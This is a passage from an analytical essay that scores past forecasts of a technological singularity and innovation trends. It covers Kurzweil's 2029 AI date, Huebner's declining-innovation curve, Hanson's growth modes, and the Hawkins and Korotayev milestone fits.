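According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly given 2029 as the year when AI can "do everything that any human being can do". Many computer scientists thought this absurdly early in 2005, but it no longer looks absurd in December 2026. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all white-collar tasks before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. If they are right, AI may pass Kurzweil's threshold for mental work at least a year early.

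Other evidence is less favourable. In Hong's tests, the leading models still fell short of what Epoch AI expects from an employee. "Everything that any human being can do" includes plumbing and nursing, and machines are much further behind in physical work. A judge who took those words literally would probably expect the forecast to fail, but might well expect it to succeed if it covered only work at a computer, which seems closer to what most people who repeat the date mean. Computerwoche's timeline gives a slightly different version, in which machine intelligence matches ours "in range and subtlety" by 2030.

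Kurzweil's curve is hard to score because his hardware forecast failed, yet the AI forecast he built on it may come out nearly right. His dates allow about six years between affordable hardware and human-level software. If computing per dollar now doubled every two and a half years, much faster than it did between Nvidia's two cards, $1,000 would buy the brain's capacity some time between 2030 and 2043, depending on the precision and on which estimate of the brain we use. Adding six years gives human-level AI between 2036 and 2049. If it arrives in 2029 instead, Kurzweil will have been too optimistic about hardware prices and too pessimistic about what people could do with the hardware they had, and the two errors will have roughly cancelled out.

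The main reason is probably the budget Kurzweil assumed. His threshold was a brain's worth of computing for $1,000, a price individuals could afford. AI companies instead spent billions of dollars on data centres, where they train one model on many thousands of chips at once and sell access to it. But using the budget for the largest machines would not have given the right date either, because supercomputers passed Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's capacity by 2013 and human-level AI did not follow within six years. A forecaster could get almost any date from 2010 to 2050 out of the same hardware trend by changing the budget.

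The 2005 appendix also gives an estimate a thousand times higher for simulating the brain in finer detail. Kurzweil's curve doesn't reach that level until 2031.

He deserves credit for part of his argument about software. Although he thought copying the brain was the most compelling route, the 2001 essay also proposes training massive neural networks to understand language. He wrote that computers would be able to read and understand documents by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. This is close to how developers later built large language models, and his date was only a few years early. But this was a judgement about methods, and it doesn't follow from the trend in computing prices.

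A single accurate date could easily be luck. If fifteen people each picked a year at random from the century after 2005, the chance that at least one would land within three years of the true date is about two in three. Kurzweil did better than a random guesser in one respect, because he has kept to 2029 since 1999 while other forecasters moved their dates. But the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had written in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge also had hardware progress in mind, but he reached that range without fitting a curve.

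I think the trend was moderately useful for predicting that computing would become vastly cheaper and that this would matter for AI, but it was little help in choosing a particular year for the singularity.

### Kurzweil's other predictions

A larger set of predictions is less selective. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to score Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They judged roughly as many of the 2009 predictions right as wrong, and more than half of the 2019 predictions plainly false.

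Getting half right ten years ahead is respectable if the predictions are bold. We would expect the poorer result for 2019 if errors grow with time, but it counts against Kurzweil's view that exponential thinking is especially good for the long term. His forecasts for 20 years ahead mostly overestimated what technology could do, although he wrote in the 2001 essay that people tend to overestimate this in the short term and underestimate it in the long term.

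Some of Kurzweil's claims are impossible to score. The essay says that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the 25 years after 2001 would bring 100 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Those 25 years ended in 2026. The figure of 100 is too high if the rate doubles smoothly, which gives only 67 years' worth in that time and takes nearly 30 years to reach 100. Kurzweil's figure works if the rate jumps at the start of each decade to the level it should reach by the end. Nobody can check whether the world got 100 years' worth, 67 or 25, because progress has no agreed unit of measurement.

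Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 is similarly hard to judge. He describes it as change so fast and profound that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history", which leaves much open to interpretation. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a more definite version, in which people multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, but testing that would require a measure of effective intelligence. Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent annual economic growth would be easier to apply, though Kurzweil never accepted it as his test.

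At least one more hardware date falls before then, around 2037, when the curve puts the price of a brain's worth of computing at one cent. Reaching that price from the RTX 5090, using 4-bit arithmetic, would require computing per dollar to double about 20 times in 12 years, or once every seven months. That might happen if AI learns to design far better chips, but on the present trend computing per dollar will fall far short.

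### Huebner's new dark age

While Kurzweil was predicting runaway progress, Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, concluded that innovation had been declining for more than a century. Huebner took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology, and divided the number in each year by world population. He reasoned that this rate should keep rising if technology has no limit, because each generation has more to build on. If there is a limit, the rate should follow a bell curve that peaks when technology is about halfway to it.

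He fitted this equation to the years from 1453 to 2003:

events per year per billion people = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × e^(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]^2)

P is world population in billions and t is the year. With a constant population, the bell curve would peak in 1832. Population growth makes the curve taller and narrower as time passes, which moves the peak to 1873. By 2024 the rate falls below three events per billion people, the highest rate Huebner found for the Dark Ages.

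Multiplying the rate by the population gives the number of important developments the curve implies for the whole world.

| Year | Events per billion people | Events worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 16 | 21 |
| 1980 | 9 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6 | 36 |
| 2026 | 2.6 | 22 |

So the forecast implied that people in 2026 would produce only about as many important developments in total as people did in 1873, despite a population more than six times as large. In an interview for Adler's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), Huebner said that the world would reach the "dark ages point" in 2024. But he also said that he was not predicting a return of the Dark Ages, since a much larger population would still produce many more innovations in total. In his paper, he cautions that he did not mean to predict exactly when the rate would reach a given level.

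The date Huebner forecast has passed, but his data series stops in 2003, and the number of entries depends on what the compilers think deserves one. The list he used has 37 entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. He cites this as a reason to think the true decline was even steeper, because most of those missions were minor improvements. But by the same standard, a compiler could easily find more than 22 entries for 2026. I think the forecast was probably wrong, though nobody could prove that from his data.

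He also claimed that technology was 85 percent of the way to its economic limit in 2004 and would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038. These percentages come from the area under the fitted curve, and they can't be tested separately from the curve because nobody can observe the limit.

### Replies to Huebner

Huebner's critics disagreed about what was wrong with the forecast. Kurzweil told Adler that the list of events was arbitrary, which is a fair objection, but he had plotted milestones from similar lists himself. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, recommended tracking capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computation, only some of which had grown exponentially.

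John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change and expected a singularity between 2040 and 2080, accepted Huebner's findings but thought Huebner had missed innovation "under the hood". A modern car contains an enormous amount of computation, in its design as well as its parts, and few historians list each improvement as an event. Huebner answered that an innovation is probably minor if the people who chronicle technology don't notice it. That seems hasty, because thousands of small improvements in chip manufacturing made modern AI affordable, and hardly any of them would appear in a history book.

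Modis took a middle position. He told Adler that the rate of change was then at its peak, with as much change ahead as behind, and that it would decline slowly. The abstract of Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, describes Huebner's result as a fall in the share of the world's people who produce innovations. This description makes the result less alarming, because world population grew fastest in poor countries, where few people had the chance to become inventors. That growth would lower the average per person even if inventors everywhere became more productive.

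Modis's own ceilings have not held up well either. In his 2012 chapter, he wrote that Internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, but it is now above 90 percent.

Huebner had anticipated the point about poor countries, and checked his result against patents granted to US residents. The number granted per head of the US population peaked in 1916. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, notes that this rate had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75 percent of the peak by 1999. Smart looked up more recent figures and found it back at 95 percent, according to a comment on stbalbach (2005), in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*. In 2019 the patent office granted about 167,000 patents to US residents, or roughly 510 per million people, which is above the top of the scale on Huebner's chart (400).

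Patents are a poor measure of innovation over such long periods, because laws change and companies sometimes file patents mainly to block competitors. The recovery therefore doesn't show that Americans are more inventive than they were in Edison's day. But Huebner had offered the patent series as more evidence of a limit, and it no longer forms a bell curve.

A much larger list also gives a different result. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract 54,079 innovations, dating up to 1999, from Wikipedia. Innovations per person rose steadily in the United States for two centuries, stagnated in Britain after the First Industrial Revolution, and fell in Germany and France after the Second World War. Huebner's peak of 1873 looks rather like the British pattern, so his source may have weighted Europe heavily.

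Wikipedia has its own biases, and probably covers recent American technology in more detail than Victorian engineering. Buera and colleagues stopped at 1999 because later innovations may not yet be fully recorded. Huebner's series came from a book published in 2004, so its figures for the last few years may have been too low for the same reason.

Some evidence supports Huebner. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less* reports that his index correlates strongly, at 0.865, with one based on Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. Historians seem to agree about when the great inventions came, although Murray's survey ends in 1950 and so can't confirm anything about later decades. The Center for Global Development also finds that innovation per researcher appears to be dropping, which fits the rising research effort behind Moore's law. Huebner may have been right that each new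 idea takes more work, but he was wrong to forecast the number of ideas from this, because the number of researchers was growing and machines might also come to do research.

Huebner listed AI among the inventions that could raise the rate of innovation again, but he gave no probability for this exception. If he had given AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2024, his forecast would have been quite modest. As it stands, readers can't tell whether progress in AI counts against his prediction or falls under the exception.

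### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's forecast has more structure than the others. He divided two million years of economic history into periods of roughly steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. To allow for gradual changes from one to the next, he combined an old mode x and a new mode y like this:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the two modes add up. A larger value makes the switch between them sharper, and a value close to zero makes it very slow. Hanson fitted three modes to 54 estimates of world output.

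| Mode | Doubling time | Year it became dominant | a for the transition into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

The industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years is surprising, since the world economy has never doubled that fast. In this model, growth in 2000 was still an average of the farming and industrial rates, so it was far below the industrial rate. The model implies growth of about 5 percent a year in 2000 and nearly 6 percent in 2020. Output would then have grown about 2.7-fold from 2000 to 2019, but it only doubled. Hanson's simpler model, a sum of four exponentials with a current doubling time of 15 years, implies about 2.4-fold growth, which is closer but still too high.

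Hanson's own test gave an early reason to doubt the three-mode model. Using data up to 1900, the simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode model predicted 22-fold growth and put the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson still preferred the three-mode model, which had the same number of constants and an average error on the full data of 1.7 percent, against 1.8 percent for the simpler one. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* includes his paper among the many that don't measure quality of fit systematically.

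Hanson dated the next transition by assuming that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings of output as one of the earlier modes had. The three-mode model gave 1976 or 1996, both already past, or 2072 if he used the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. Counting doublings in a different way gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. The simpler model's dates ran from 1963 to 2162. A spread of two centuries is about what one should expect with two or three past transitions to learn from, and Hanson deserves credit for printing all the dates.

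If the next mode of growth is as much faster than industry as industry was than farming, the economy will double every one to three weeks. At 2.3 weeks, the slow end of Hanson's range, output would grow more than six-million-fold in a year.

Hanson's wording became more cautious over time. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message from June 1998, he said that a transition might come "within the next 50 years or so" (Hanson 1998). In the May 2000 version, he said that the world would likely see one within a century. A later version, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, says "could see", and his abstract says only that the history "weakly suggests" one. The later wording is better calibrated but harder to prove wrong. In a complaint that appears on Overcoming Bias, a reader remarked that if growth took off in 2130, Hanson would be right and most people who had heard the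 forecast would be dead.

We would also learn little from an early check. In Hanson's example of a transition in the 2040s, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 percent of its old value in 2040 and by 6 percent in 2041. Growth of 3 percent a year would rise to about 3.01 percent and then 3.2 percent, well within normal variation. Yet by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

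Income per person in the most advanced economies has grown steadily since 1900, at about 2 percent a year according to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. This is evidence against a smooth hyperbola, but only very weak evidence against the sudden jump Hanson predicted.

If AI does cause a jump in growth this century, Hanson could fairly claim to have seen that one was possible. But his evidence for the timing was not independent of the other singularity dates. The 2000 version of his paper supports the idea of a new growth mode by citing Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions that a desktop computer would match the human brain in the mid-2020s.

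### Successes that nobody can check

The forecast from Hawkins shows how easily a vague prediction can appear to succeed. His equation for the date of each mindstep, as Sandberg gives it, is:

date = −30,629 + 98,048 × (1/4 + 1/4^2 + … + 1/4^n)

Each gap between mindsteps is a quarter as long as the one before. The formula gives 1926 for n = 4 and late 2021 for n = 5. The next mindsteps would follow in 2045, the year Kurzweil predicted for the singularity, and in 2051, with infinitely many more before the end of 2053. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a year after the mindstep predicted for 2021.

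This is less remarkable than it may look, because Hawkins had only five data points and no rule for recognising a sixth. If ChatGPT had never appeared, the sixth might have been the pandemic, the spread of remote work or the first images from the James Webb Space Telescope. The same lack of a rule allowed Modis to count AI as a milestone in 2023.

Forecasters can also replace a date before it arrives. Korotayev found critical dates of 2027 and 2029 in two series of milestones. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022) fitted the same type of hyperbola to a different list, the phases in the history of technology over the last 40,000 years. The fit was again excellent, with an R² of 0.99, but the singularity moved to the early twenty-second century, which today's readers are unlikely to live to see. Grinin and his colleagues expect technological growth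 to speed up after the 2030s and slow down towards the end of this century, as populations age.
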